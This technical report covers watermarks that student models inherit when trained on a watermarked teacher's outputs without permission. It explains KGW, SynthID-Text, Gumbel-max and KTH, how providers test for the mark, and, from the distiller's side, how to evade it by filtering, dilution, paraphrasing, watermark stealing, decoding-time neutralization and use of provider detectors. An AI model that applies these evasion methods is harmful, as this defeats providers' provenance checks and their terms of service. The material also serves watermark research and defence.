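# Removing inherited watermarks from models distilled without permission

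## Distillation, text watermarks and how a student inherits them

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It cheaply gives the student abilities that were expensive to develop in the teacher, and several AI companies forbid competitors to use it on their models. Some of the same companies now watermark the text their models write by adding a slight statistical bias to the choice of words, which readers cannot see but the holder of a secret key can test for. A student trained on this text picks up a faint copy of the bias, called the inherited watermark. A company can use it to test whether a rival model was trained on its own model's outputs, so the rival's developer has a reason to remove it.

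In this report, the provider runs the teacher, holds the watermark key and tests suspect models. The distiller trains a student on the teacher's outputs without permission.

### Training on another model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model samples the next token according to them.

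A student can learn from those probabilities directly. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this logit-based distillation, in which training pushes the student's whole distribution towards the teacher's at every position in a text. It requires the teacher's scores and a shared vocabulary. Sampling-based distillation requires neither. The distiller sends prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it. Teacher and student may differ in size, design and vocabulary. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained the small open model Pythia 1.4B on text from Llama 2 7B. A distiller who has paid access to someone else's model, but not to its weights or probabilities, has to use this method.

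Distillation needs only a modest amount of text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a raw language model to follow instructions using 100,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, all written by another model. The usual alternative is to pay people to write and grade such examples, which takes expertise. Distillation appeals to competitors because they could obtain part of the result of a provider's training for the price of the queries. Providers ban it because they paid for that training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, list OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama among the services whose terms prohibit using outputs to train competing models.

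Such a term is hard to enforce from outside. A distiller can spread its queries over many accounts or buy answers through intermediaries, and the provider then cannot tell which of its millions of answers ended up in a training set. A trace in the text itself would avoid this problem.

### The green-list watermark

Most research on inherited watermarks uses a scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Later papers call it KGW, after the initials of the paper's first three authors. Each time the teacher generates a token, the scheme works as follows.

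1. The teacher reads the text so far and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A hash function combines the prefix, meaning the n − 1 tokens just before the new one, with the secret key and returns a number. The window size n counts the new token too. In the original version the prefix is a single token, so n = 2.
3. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same prefix and key always give the same split.
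4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
5. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the teacher draws its token.

With n = 1 there is no prefix to hash, and one fixed green list applies everywhere.

The bias has more effect when the model spreads probability evenly across many tokens. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, it multiplies the weight of each green token by e², about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If every token were equally likely, the share of green choices would rise from 25% to about 71%. If a red token had a probability of 99%, it would keep about 93% even if every other token were green. The word after "Barack" will almost always be "Obama", whichever list it is on. Text with few plausible alternatives at each step, such as computer code or a recited poem, therefore carries little of the watermark.

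To test a text, the provider recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key for this, and no access to the model that wrote the text. Without a watermark, a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The z-score measures how far the real count lies above that figure, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. On average, 9 tokens would be green by chance, but the text has 28. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 36), or about 2.6, so the count is 19/2.6 ≈ 7.3 standard deviations above average (the paper gives 7.4).

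### Reading p-values, and why more text makes a stronger test

A z-score translates into a p-value, the probability that text with no connection to the watermark would score at least as high by chance. Unmarked texts have an average p-value of about 0.5. A z-score of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000, and the 36-token example to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text with 65 green tokens out of 100, which has a p-value of roughly one in a thousand when γ = 0.5. A provider that flags texts at this level will falsely flag about one in every thousand unmarked texts.

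The formula has a consequence on which much of the contest between provider and distiller turns. Call the excess the amount by which the share of green tokens in a text lies above γ. Dividing the top and bottom of the z-score by T gives

z = excess × √T / √(γ(1 − γ))

For a fixed excess of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose a student's text contains 27% green tokens where 25% is normal. In 100 tokens, z is about 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 tokens it is 4.6, and in a million it is 46. The provider needs about 7,500 tokens to reach z = 4. If the distiller halves the excess to one percentage point, the provider needs 30,000. So a countermeasure that only shrinks the trace makes the provider collect more text, but a provider who can keep querying the student may still find it.

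Measured values follow the square-root rule closely. Pan and colleagues trained the open model Llama-7b on the answers of a KGW-marked teacher with n = 2, then tested the student's output in blocks. The median p-values were 4 × 10⁻²⁸ for blocks of 10,000 tokens, 4 × 10⁻⁵³ for 20,000 and 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for 30,000. These correspond to z-scores of about 10.9, 15.3 and 18.8. Given the first score, the rule predicts 15.4 and 18.9 for the other two. The size of the p-value's exponent grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, which is why p-values in this literature can be so small. A p-value is therefore of little use as a measure of a mark's strength unless the number of tokens is also given.

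All this assumes that each scored token is an independent coin toss. Repetition breaks the assumption because the same prefix and token always get the same colour, so a text that repeats a green pair fifty times would count one chance result fifty times. De-duplication fixes this by scoring each combination of prefix and token only once. The provider often prompts the student with watermarked text, which the student may copy, so the test must also skip prefixes that already occur in the prompt. Sander and colleagues tested a student that had never trained on marked text, using only the text it produced. The average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ without these rules, a false alarm, but 0.42 with them, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

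### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, also hashes a prefix with a key, but it replaces the green list with a knockout tournament among candidate tokens. Both Pan and colleagues and Fernandez and colleagues describe the procedure. The hash sets up m scoring functions, g₁ to gₘ, each of which randomly gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The model then draws 2ᵐ candidates from its ordinary probabilities, sometimes with repeats, and the candidates compete in pairs. The token with the higher g₁ value wins in the first round, g₂ decides the second round, and so on until one token remains. Ties are broken at random.

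A tournament with m = 2 needs four candidates. Say the text so far is "The soup was" and the model draws "hot", "salty", "hot" and "thin". If g₁ is 0 for "hot" and 1 for the other two words, "salty" beats the first "hot" and "thin" beats the second. If g₂ is 0 for "salty" and 1 for "thin", the model writes "thin". The scores depend on the preceding text, so "hot" may well win after a different prefix.

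The winners tend to have high scores. When two different tokens meet, each with an even chance of a 1, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. When a token meets itself there is nothing to choose, so here too the mark fades wherever the next word is nearly certain. For detection the provider takes the mean g-value over all T tokens and all m rounds:

mean g = (sum of all g-values) / (m × T)

Unmarked text should average 0.5. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the same square-root arithmetic applies, with mT tosses in place of T. For example, 200 tokens with 30 rounds give 6,000 values. The standard deviation of their mean is about 0.0065, so a mean of 0.52 gives a z-score of about 3.1. Fernandez and colleagues explain that a mean that gives the early rounds more weight detects better than a plain mean, because later rounds have fewer distinct candidates and so hold less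 evidence.

SynthID-Text disturbs the teacher's writing less than KGW. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the family of methods SynthID-Text belongs to, in which the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between words, and no word gains a general advantage. That is true across many prefixes, but after any single prefix, a given key always produces the same scores, so the same words are chosen more often whenever that prefix recurs. A student can learn this kind of pattern.

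The provider chooses the window size. According to the documentation for Google's open-source release, *SynthID*, the recommended default length is 5, and longer windows make the mark easier to detect but more fragile under editing. The window size also strongly affects how much of the mark a student inherits.

### How the mark passes to a student

A student can inherit a watermark without anyone intending it. Training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's next token. If the teacher picks green tokens 71% of the time after some common prefix, compared with 25% in unmarked text, the student predicts better by favoring the same tokens. It learns this bias from token frequencies, without seeing the key or the green list. Because the green lists for different prefixes are unrelated, a student of a teacher with n above 1 shows the bias mainly after prefixes that appeared in its training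 data.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. They generated 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens, trained the student on them once, and then sampled 200-token passages from it in the ordinary way. For the settings that bias the teacher most strongly, the median p-value of a single passage was below 0.0001. Milder settings left a weaker trace, but the student's text was still distinguishable from unmarked text. They were partly interested in making use of inheritance, since a model whose weights produce marked text could be released openly and keep its watermark.

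Sander and colleagues studied unwelcome inheritance, in which only part of the training data comes from the marked teacher. They borrowed the term radioactivity from Sablayrolles and colleagues, who in 2020 had altered images so that any classifier trained on them carried a detectable trace. A teacher is α-radioactive for a given test if that test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that the student did not train on the teacher's outputs. In their main experiment, the teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B with KGW at n = 3, and the student was the older Llama-1-7B. They varied the share of marked text in the student's training data from none to all. The distiller could not have noticed the watermark from benchmark scores, because the average over four question-answering, mathematics and coding tests stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 at every share they reported.

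A positive test shows only that the student trained on text with the teacher's watermark. The distiller may have obtained that text without querying the teacher, since human annotators sometimes paste in a chatbot's answers and watermarked text circulates on the web. Inheritance also makes forgery possible, because a student that has learned the watermark can write text that the provider's detector misidentifies as the teacher's. Gu and colleagues demonstrated such a forgery and concluded that a watermark should not be used to attribute text to a specific model.

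### What the provider has to work with

The provider can find a smaller trace of the watermark if it has the student's weights than if it can only read the student's replies. If the distiller has published the weights, or the provider can obtain them lawfully, the provider can use what Sander and colleagues call reading mode. It feeds marked text from the teacher through the student and checks, at each position, whether the token that the student predicts next is green. Every position then has a context in which the watermark biased the teacher toward green tokens. If the provider can only send prompts and read replies, it has to score the student's own writing, where many prefixes never occurred in the training data and add only noise. The provider can reduce this noise with a filter that scores only tokens whose prefix appears in the teacher's marked output. In a test where 1% of the training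 data was marked, scoring 75,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it.

What the provider knows about the training data matters just as much. A provider that has stored every answer it sold to the distiller can prompt the student with the same questions it was trained on. If the distiller used anonymous or scattered accounts, the provider must generate new text that resembles what it suspects the student was trained on. The table gives Sander and colleagues' results for the four combinations, along with the share of watermarked text in the student's training data.

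| | Provider has the student's weights | Provider has only the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the training prompts and answers | p below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% marked |
| Provider does not know them | p below 10⁻⁵ at 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ at 10% marked |

The columns also differ in the effort the tests required. The tests with access to the weights scored 225,000 tokens. For the tests without access, the student had to write about 1.5 million tokens, which took on the order of 10,000 queries, and 600,000 of those tokens were left to score.

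The lower right cell is the realistic case for a commercial rival, and Pan and colleagues assume unknown training prompts in their study of removal. A wrong guess about the data also hurts the provider most in this case. Sander and colleagues trained a student entirely on marked English text and prompted it in several languages. With the same number of tokens, English prompts gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, while prompts in four other languages gave values between about 10⁻⁸ and 0.008. A provider can test in many languages or subjects and combine the p-values, but this takes more queries.

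### Which models now mark their text

*Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind turned on SynthID for text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024. Distillers are more likely to collect text through a programming interface (API), and until recently it was unclear whether Gemini's API text was also watermarked. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first wrote that it was not, then checked with the team and wrote that it was. A further reply added that no public tool exists to check the text. Forum answers are weak evidence, and nobody in the thread said when API watermarking began.

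Since then, the main push for watermarking has come from European law. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The code does not require a watermark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, and the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from the marking requirement. Both exemptions matter for distillation because short answers and code are common training material.

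On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The mark would apply worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it by region. Coverage has since widened, and by early December Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as watermarked, with caveats for some older ones, on its own API and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Detection was in private preview, open to regulators, researchers, the media and some other organisations.

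OpenAI's plan is narrower. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). If an API customer doesn't opt in, the text they collect has no watermark for a student model to inherit. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

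None of these companies presented its watermark as a defence against distillation. Google DeepMind cited misinformation and phishing, and Anthropic gives compliance with the AI Act as its reason. Pan and colleagues link the spread of watermarks to their ability to expose distillation, but the companies' own accounts suggest that inheritance is a by-product. The design of Claude's mark is consistent with this. It contains nothing about the user or the organisation, so the provider could not use even a clear positive test on a student to identify the account that collected the text. The inheritance experiments used open models and the researchers' own keys, so they do not show how strongly Gemini's or Claude's mark would pass to a student.

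### Where a distiller can act

The distiller controls most of the steps between the teacher's answer and the provider's test. It chooses which answers to keep, so it can discard those that seem to carry the strongest watermark, if it has some way to tell. It can also mix the answers with text from people or other models. Either way, the watermark's bias appears less often in the student's training data.

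A distiller can also rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them. In untargeted paraphrasing, an ordinary paraphrasing model replaces many of the teacher's word choices with its own, without any knowledge of the watermark's rule. Targeted paraphrasing takes more work. The distiller first estimates from the teacher's outputs which tokens the rule favours after which prefixes, which researchers call watermark stealing, and then has the paraphraser steer away from those tokens.

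The distiller can also use the same estimate after training. A distiller who runs the student as a service controls its decoding, the step that turns logits into text, and can subtract the estimated bias from the logits each time the student generates text. Pan and colleagues call this watermark neutralization. It doesn't change the student's weights, so anyone who obtains them also gets the trace. To change the weights, the distiller has to train the student again, for instance on human-written text, but this may damage the abilities copied from the teacher before it overwrites the bias.

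## What decides how strong the inherited watermark is

How much a distiller has to remove depends on how much of the watermark the student inherited. With some settings, the provider can detect the watermark in a paragraph or two of the student's writing, while with others a million tokens are not enough. The window size matters most, but the watermarking scheme, the student model and the training method also have an effect.

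### How Pan and colleagues measured inheritance

Pan and colleagues used the same experimental design for all their tests of inheritance and removal. The teacher was GLM-4-9b-chat, an open chat model with nine billion parameters. With the watermark switched on, they asked it for batches of 20 varied instructions with answers of under 100 words, until they had 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. They then trained two students on the pairs for three epochs (passes through the data). The students were Llama-7b, Meta's 2023 model, and the newer, much smaller Llama-3.2-1b. They repeated this for each scheme and window size. For KGW, they set γ = 0.5 and δ = 3, which they consider strong but still practical, because a larger δ noticeably damages the text. For SynthID-Text, they used 30 tournament rounds.

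They tested for the watermark in a setting where the provider sees only the student's text and does not know the training prompts. They had the students continue passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They then divided the students' text into blocks of equal length, calculated a p-value for each block and reported the median.

Three benchmarks measured what the student had learned from the teacher. ARC Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and MTBench has open-ended tasks scored out of 10. Training on watermarked answers raised Llama-7b's MTBench score from 2.64 to between 3.75 and 4.24, depending on the watermark, while unmarked answers from the same teacher raised it to 3.99. Its ARC score rose from 42% to between 44% and 48% with watermarked answers, and to 45% with unmarked ones. So the watermark itself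 does little to reduce the benefit of training on the teacher's answers. Llama-3.2-1b gained less from its training. Its MTBench score rose from 2.78 to between 2.88 and 3.46, so a countermeasure has less improvement to preserve on this benchmark.

### Window size

The table shows the results for Llama-7b in blocks of a million tokens. The share of green tokens is calculated from the p-value and the z-score formula. Without a watermark, it would be 50%.

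| Window size | KGW, median p-value | KGW, implied share of green tokens | SynthID-Text, median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 67.3% | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| n = 2 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 55.4% | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| n = 3 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 50.5% | 0.58 |
| n = 4 | 0.14 | 50.05% | 0.64 |

The excess of green tokens shrinks by a factor of about three from n = 1 to n = 2, and by a further factor of about eleven from n = 2 to n = 3. The amount of text the provider needs grows with the inverse square of the excess, so it rises much faster than the excess shrinks. To reach a z-score of 4, the provider needs about 130 tokens at n = 1, 1,400 at n = 2 and 160,000 at n = 3. At n = 4 it would need about 14 million, if the tiny excess there is real.

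The inherited watermark weakens as the window size n grows, even when the watermark in the teacher's text is about equally strong. In their 2024 study, Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on watermarked text. The training texts were about equally easy to detect at each window size they compared, with average p-values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ for 100 tokens. When they scored 30,000 tokens of each student's own writing, the p-value for KGW was about 10⁻⁴⁴ at n = 2, 10⁻¹⁰ at n = 3 and 0.04 at n = 5.

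This is because the student has to learn a separate rule for every prefix. At n = 2 a prefix is a single token, and common ones such as "the" occur many thousands of times in the training data, often enough for the student to learn the teacher's preference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible prefixes at n = 2 but 2.5 billion at n = 3, so the same training data contains only a few examples for most of the rules at n = 3.

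Pan and colleagues sorted prefixes by how often they appeared in the training data. The more frequent a prefix was, the more often the student followed it with a token that the watermark favoured. For prefixes that made up less than 0.005% of the data, the student's choices were close to those in unmarked text. In a training set of 20 million tokens, a prefix at this threshold occurs about 1,000 times. At most 20,000 different prefixes can be that frequent, whatever the window size.

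Long windows also weaken the provider's test. As n grows, more of the prefixes in the student's output appeared rarely or never in its training data, and these add only noise.

The smaller student inherited a stronger watermark. At n = 3, a million tokens from Llama-3.2-1b gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸⁷ for KGW, compared with 2 × 10⁻²³ for Llama-7b. For SynthID-Text the p-value was 2 × 10⁻³², whereas no watermark had been detected in Llama-7b. Size is probably not the cause, since Sander and colleagues got nearly the same result for students with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Vocabulary may matter more. Llama-7b's has 32,000 tokens and Llama-3.2-1b's has about 128,000, closer to the teacher's roughly 150,000. Token-level preferences may be easier to copy when the student divides text much as the teacher does, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

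### The watermarking scheme

Two schemes with the same window size can leave very different traces, because they can hash different parts of the prefix. In plain KGW, a change to any token of the prefix changes the green list. MinHash, a variant of KGW, uses only the prefix token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, and another variant, SkipHash, uses only the first token of the prefix. Both were meant to help the watermark survive editing. At n = 3, Pan and colleagues found that MinHash left a much stronger trace than plain KGW, with p-values of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ in Llama-7b and 5 × 10⁻³⁸⁵ in Llama-3.2-1b. This fits the prefix-frequency explanation, since many different prefixes share one green list under MinHash. SkipHash also has only one green list per token, but its trace was stronger than plain KGW's only in Llama-7b (4 × 10⁻³⁹) and was weaker in Llama-3.2-1b (3 × 10⁻⁴⁷). The link between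 the next word and a token two places back may be harder for the student to learn.

SynthID-Text has two versions, and Pan and colleagues used the distorting one, which marks every occurrence of a prefix and gives up some text quality for a stronger signal. The non-distorting version applies the watermark only the first time a prefix appears in a text and samples normally when it recurs, so that the watermark doesn't make the text more repetitive. The distorting version's extra marks fall on repeated prefixes, which a student learns best, so the figures from Pan and colleagues probably overstate what a student would inherit from the non-distorting version. The difference would be extreme at n = 1, where every token has the same empty prefix and the non-distorting version would mark only the first token of each text. A company that sells its model's text has reason to avoid distortion, and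 Anthropic says its method has no practical impact on the quality of Claude's output.

A student can inherit even a distortion-free watermark. A third scheme, Gumbel-max, uses the prefix and the key to give each token a random number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability. But as with SynthID-Text, a fixed key leaves a pattern after each prefix that a student can learn. Gu and colleagues trained students on Gumbel-max and on KGW with δ = 2, and tested passages of 200 tokens. At n = 3, the median p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for Gumbel-max and 0.1 for KGW. Part of this gap comes from repetition. In the Gumbel-max student's passages, 34% of three-token sequences were duplicates, compared with 3% for the untrained model. The inherited Gumbel-max watermark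 gets weaker with longer windows too, with a p-value of 0.3 at n = 5.

The KTH watermark uses a secret list of keys, held by the provider, instead of prefixes. Each key assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary. The model starts at a random place in the list and uses one key after another, favouring tokens with high numbers. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the list. Pan and colleagues found almost no trace of KTH in their student models, with median p-values of 0.31 and 0.32.

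That result is weaker evidence than it looks. They tested only 256 tokens at a time and compared each text with 100 random key lists, so no p-value could fall much below 0.01. The watermark had also damaged the teacher's output, making its answers shorter and less likely to follow the required format. Gu and colleagues used the same list length of 256 and found that a student did inherit KTH. Their median p-value was 10⁻⁴, the lowest their test could give, and the test ranked a passage by the student above a human-written one 97% of the time. They trained on much more text, in complete passages that each followed the key list from a single starting point. Short question-and-answer pairs therefore seem to be a poor way to transmit KTH.

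### How the distiller trains the student

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) states that the more closely a model fits watermarked data, the more of the token-level bias it memorises. Sander and colleagues measured the effect of several training choices on fully marked data, scoring 10,000 of the student's predictions in reading mode each time. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Going from one epoch to four lowered it from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻³⁵, with most of the gain in the second epoch. Training with Q-LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, only lowered it to 10⁻¹¹. A distiller who uses Q-LoRA to save memory will also leave a fainter trace.

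Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A low temperature makes the inherited watermark harder to detect if the teacher uses it, but easier if the student does. A teacher at low temperature nearly always writes its most likely token, so the watermark can rarely change which token it picks. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that the usual test on a student's text loses most of its power if the teacher wrote the training data at low temperature. When Gu and colleagues lowered the temperature of a KGW student from 1 to 0.5, the p-value of a 200-token passage fell from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁹. A distiller that runs its student as a service decides whether customers, including a provider testing for its watermark, can change the student's temperature.

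### Why the provider needs an unmarked comparison

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the unmarked baseline for KGW stayed between 0.34 and 0.60, close to the ideal 0.5. But for SynthID-Text at n = 1, it was 0.967 for 1,000 tokens, 0.995 for 2,000 and 0.999 for 3,000. Chance would not produce such a steady rise. All three correspond to a mean g-value of about 0.495, slightly below the 0.5 the theory assumes. At n = 1 each token has the same g-values wherever it occurs, and this key evidently gave low values to some common words. More text makes such a bias look more significant, just as it does with a real watermark.

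Here the error favoured the distiller. The marked Llama-7b scored 7.3 standard deviations above the theoretical average on 3,000 tokens, but 10.4 above the unmarked baseline. The correction also casts doubt on the apparent absence of SynthID-Text from Llama-7b at n = 3. The p-value of 0.58 is consistent with chance, but the baseline p-value for the same number of tokens was 0.987, which corresponds to a score about two standard deviations lower. This hints at a weak trace but does not establish one. The paper also lists identical baseline values for both students, so at least one of them was not compared with an unmarked version of itself.

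Another key could just as easily give common words high values. With a bias of the same size in that direction, 30,000 tokens from a model that had never seen the teacher's text would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, and the provider would accuse an innocent company. De-duplication doesn't help at n = 1, because scoring each distinct token once would discard nearly all of the text. Fernandez and colleagues warn that it may not be enough even with longer windows, because some word sequences are much more common than others. They tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values were closest to an even spread. A provider has to do this before it starts watermarking, but afterwards it can still run the same test on models it knows did not train on its outputs.

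### Reasoning traces

Most of these experiments used short answers or ordinary prose, but distillers now also collect reasoning traces, the long step-by-step solutions that some models write before answering. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student inherits SynthID-Text, Gumbel-max or TextSeal, their own variant of Gumbel-max, from such traces. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 5,000 mathematics problems under each watermark. After removing wrong, unfinished and repetitive traces, the researchers had roughly 2,000 to 2,400 per watermark for training the student, Qwen2.5-3B. The hash used the three preceding tokens, so n = 4, the window size at which Pan and colleagues detected no inherited watermark.

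All three marks reached the student, with p-values of about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. TextSeal's exact value is uncertain because a separate comparison in the paper gives 10⁻¹¹⁰ under what appears to be the same test. The ranking does not show which mark is easiest to inherit, because TextSeal had more training traces than Gumbel-max and its test gave more weight to positions where several next words were plausible. When all students trained on equal amounts of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest signal.

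The test was also the most favourable a provider could run. The researchers used reading mode on the traces the student had trained on, so the student had already seen every prefix, and they scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per watermark. Pan and colleagues instead scored free writing on unrelated web topics. A mark at n = 4 can therefore be present in a student's weights but undetectable in its ordinary output.

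Chang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the provider has only the student's text. They trained 1,200 students on mathematical traces from the same teacher and set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag one unmarked model in a thousand. The usual test, which counts favoured tokens, detected 29% of the students when the hash used one preceding token (n = 2) and 1.3% when it used three (n = 4).

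Their own test, which compares weight changes rather than counting tokens, caught 79% and 45%. The provider takes a small clean model and calculates how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It does the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with many decoy keys. After subtracting the changes that unmarked models' answers also call for, it ranks the keys by how closely the direction of their weight changes matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. Ranking against decoys also calibrates the test, because no key has to meet a theoretical average. Setup takes a lot of computation, since the teacher must write a fresh set of answers for every decoy key, and the test still loses power as the window grows.

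### The provider's dilemma over window size

A provider may also want a long window because it makes the watermark's rule harder to learn from the teacher's answers. A distiller has to estimate the preferred tokens for each prefix, and a longer window leaves fewer examples of each. But the student learns from the same examples, so it inherits less of the watermark too. Pan and colleagues therefore designed their removal methods to estimate rules only for windows of up to three tokens and, above n = 1, only for prefixes over the 0.005% threshold, because the student had learned little else that needed removing.

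A provider that lengthens the window to protect the rule gives up much of its ability to detect distillation. Google recommends a default length of 5 for SynthID-Text, which is already longer than any at which Pan and colleagues could find a trace of the watermark in Llama-7b's writing. MinHash reduces this loss by letting many prefixes share a rule, but the distiller then has fewer rules to estimate.

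## Discarding marked samples and diluting the rest

The most direct way to keep a watermark out of a student model is to keep marked text out of its training data. Some distillers can do this because they have a mixed pool, such as web pages, chat logs bought from a broker and answers from several models, and only part of it carries the provider's watermark. But if a distiller collects every answer from one teacher that marks all its text, a perfect filter would discard the whole training set, and an imperfect one would keep only the answers in which the watermark happened to be weak.

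### How much a filter removes

Suppose a watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. The distiller sets a limit on green tokens that only 1% of unmarked samples exceed, and discards every sample above it. For 200-token samples, the limit is 116 green tokens. Marked samples average 120 with a standard deviation of about 7, so about 31% of them stay within the limit. If half of a pool of 1,000 samples was marked, the filter leaves about 155 marked samples and 495 unmarked ones, so 24% of the remaining samples are still marked.

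The marked samples that pass the filter have only about 56% green tokens on average, because the filter has removed the greener ones. Across the whole pool, the excess of green tokens falls from 5 percentage points to about 1.4. If the student's excess shrinks in the same proportion, the provider needs about 13 times as much text to detect it. Longer samples are much easier to sort. At 800 tokens, the limit is about 433 green tokens, marked samples average 480, and only about one marked sample in 3,000 passes.

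The same filter is inefficient when all the answers come from the marked teacher. With 200-token answers, the distiller would have to collect more than three times as many as it keeps, and would reduce the excess only from 10 points to 6. The provider could offset this reduction with less than three times as much text. With 800-token answers, the distiller would have to collect about 3,000 for each one it keeps. The filter would also tend to keep bare facts and code and discard essays, because the watermark is weaker where the teacher had few words to choose from.

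A stricter limit removes more of the watermark but also discards more clean text. If the distiller discards every 200-token sample with more than 50% green tokens, only about 0.2% of the marked samples remain, but half of the unmarked ones are lost too. The remaining clean text has only about 47% green tokens, so a student trained on it would learn to slightly avoid them, and a provider could test for that too.

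### Detectors that providers offer

Nobody can count green tokens without the key, so the distiller needs someone else's detector or a substitute for one. Several providers run detectors, but none gives commercial distillers open access. Anthropic's private preview is limited to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act, though Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Google's detector portal covers images, audio and video, and is open only to journalists and verification professionals, according to its *SynthID Detector onboarding form*. Google has also released the SynthID-Text code, but it cannot test for Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

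Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its detector, which finds the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false alarms, and in about 95% of 400-token passages. If a distiller used such a detector to filter a half-marked pool, about 17% of the remaining text would be marked at the shorter length and 5% at the longer. Editing would let more marked text through. In OpenAI's tests, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, according to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026). Text from the web has often been edited, so more of it would get through the filter, though it would also have less of the watermark left for a model to inherit.

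Using the provider's own detector carries a further risk, because the distiller must submit its training data to the company it wants to hide from. A provider that keeps the queries would know much of what the student trained on. In experiments by Sander and colleagues, this knowledge let the provider detect a student from the student's text alone, even when only 1% of its training data was marked.

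A detector's usefulness as a filter also depends on what it returns. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that return a yes or no, a p-value for the whole text, or a score for every token. The distiller has to accept the provider's threshold if the detector returns only a yes or no, but can choose a stricter one if it returns a p-value.

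Their own experiments remove watermarks from texts, not student models, but one of their attacks uses the detector as a filter. The attacker generates several paraphrases of a marked text and keeps the first one that the detector does not flag. Against a Gumbel-max watermark with one key, this succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for paraphrasing without a detector. Token-level scores let the attacker steer each word away from the watermark while rewriting, which raised the success rate to 99.9%.

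Milis and colleagues propose that a provider use two keys, choose between them at random for each token, and publish a detector for only one. This would also weaken the public detector as a filter. If the watermark in the 200-token example were split this way, the public detector would count only 55% of tokens as green, and about 82% of marked samples would go undetected at the same false-alarm rate. These samples would keep the private half of the watermark at full strength, and the provider could still test the student for it.

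### Testing the source instead of the sample

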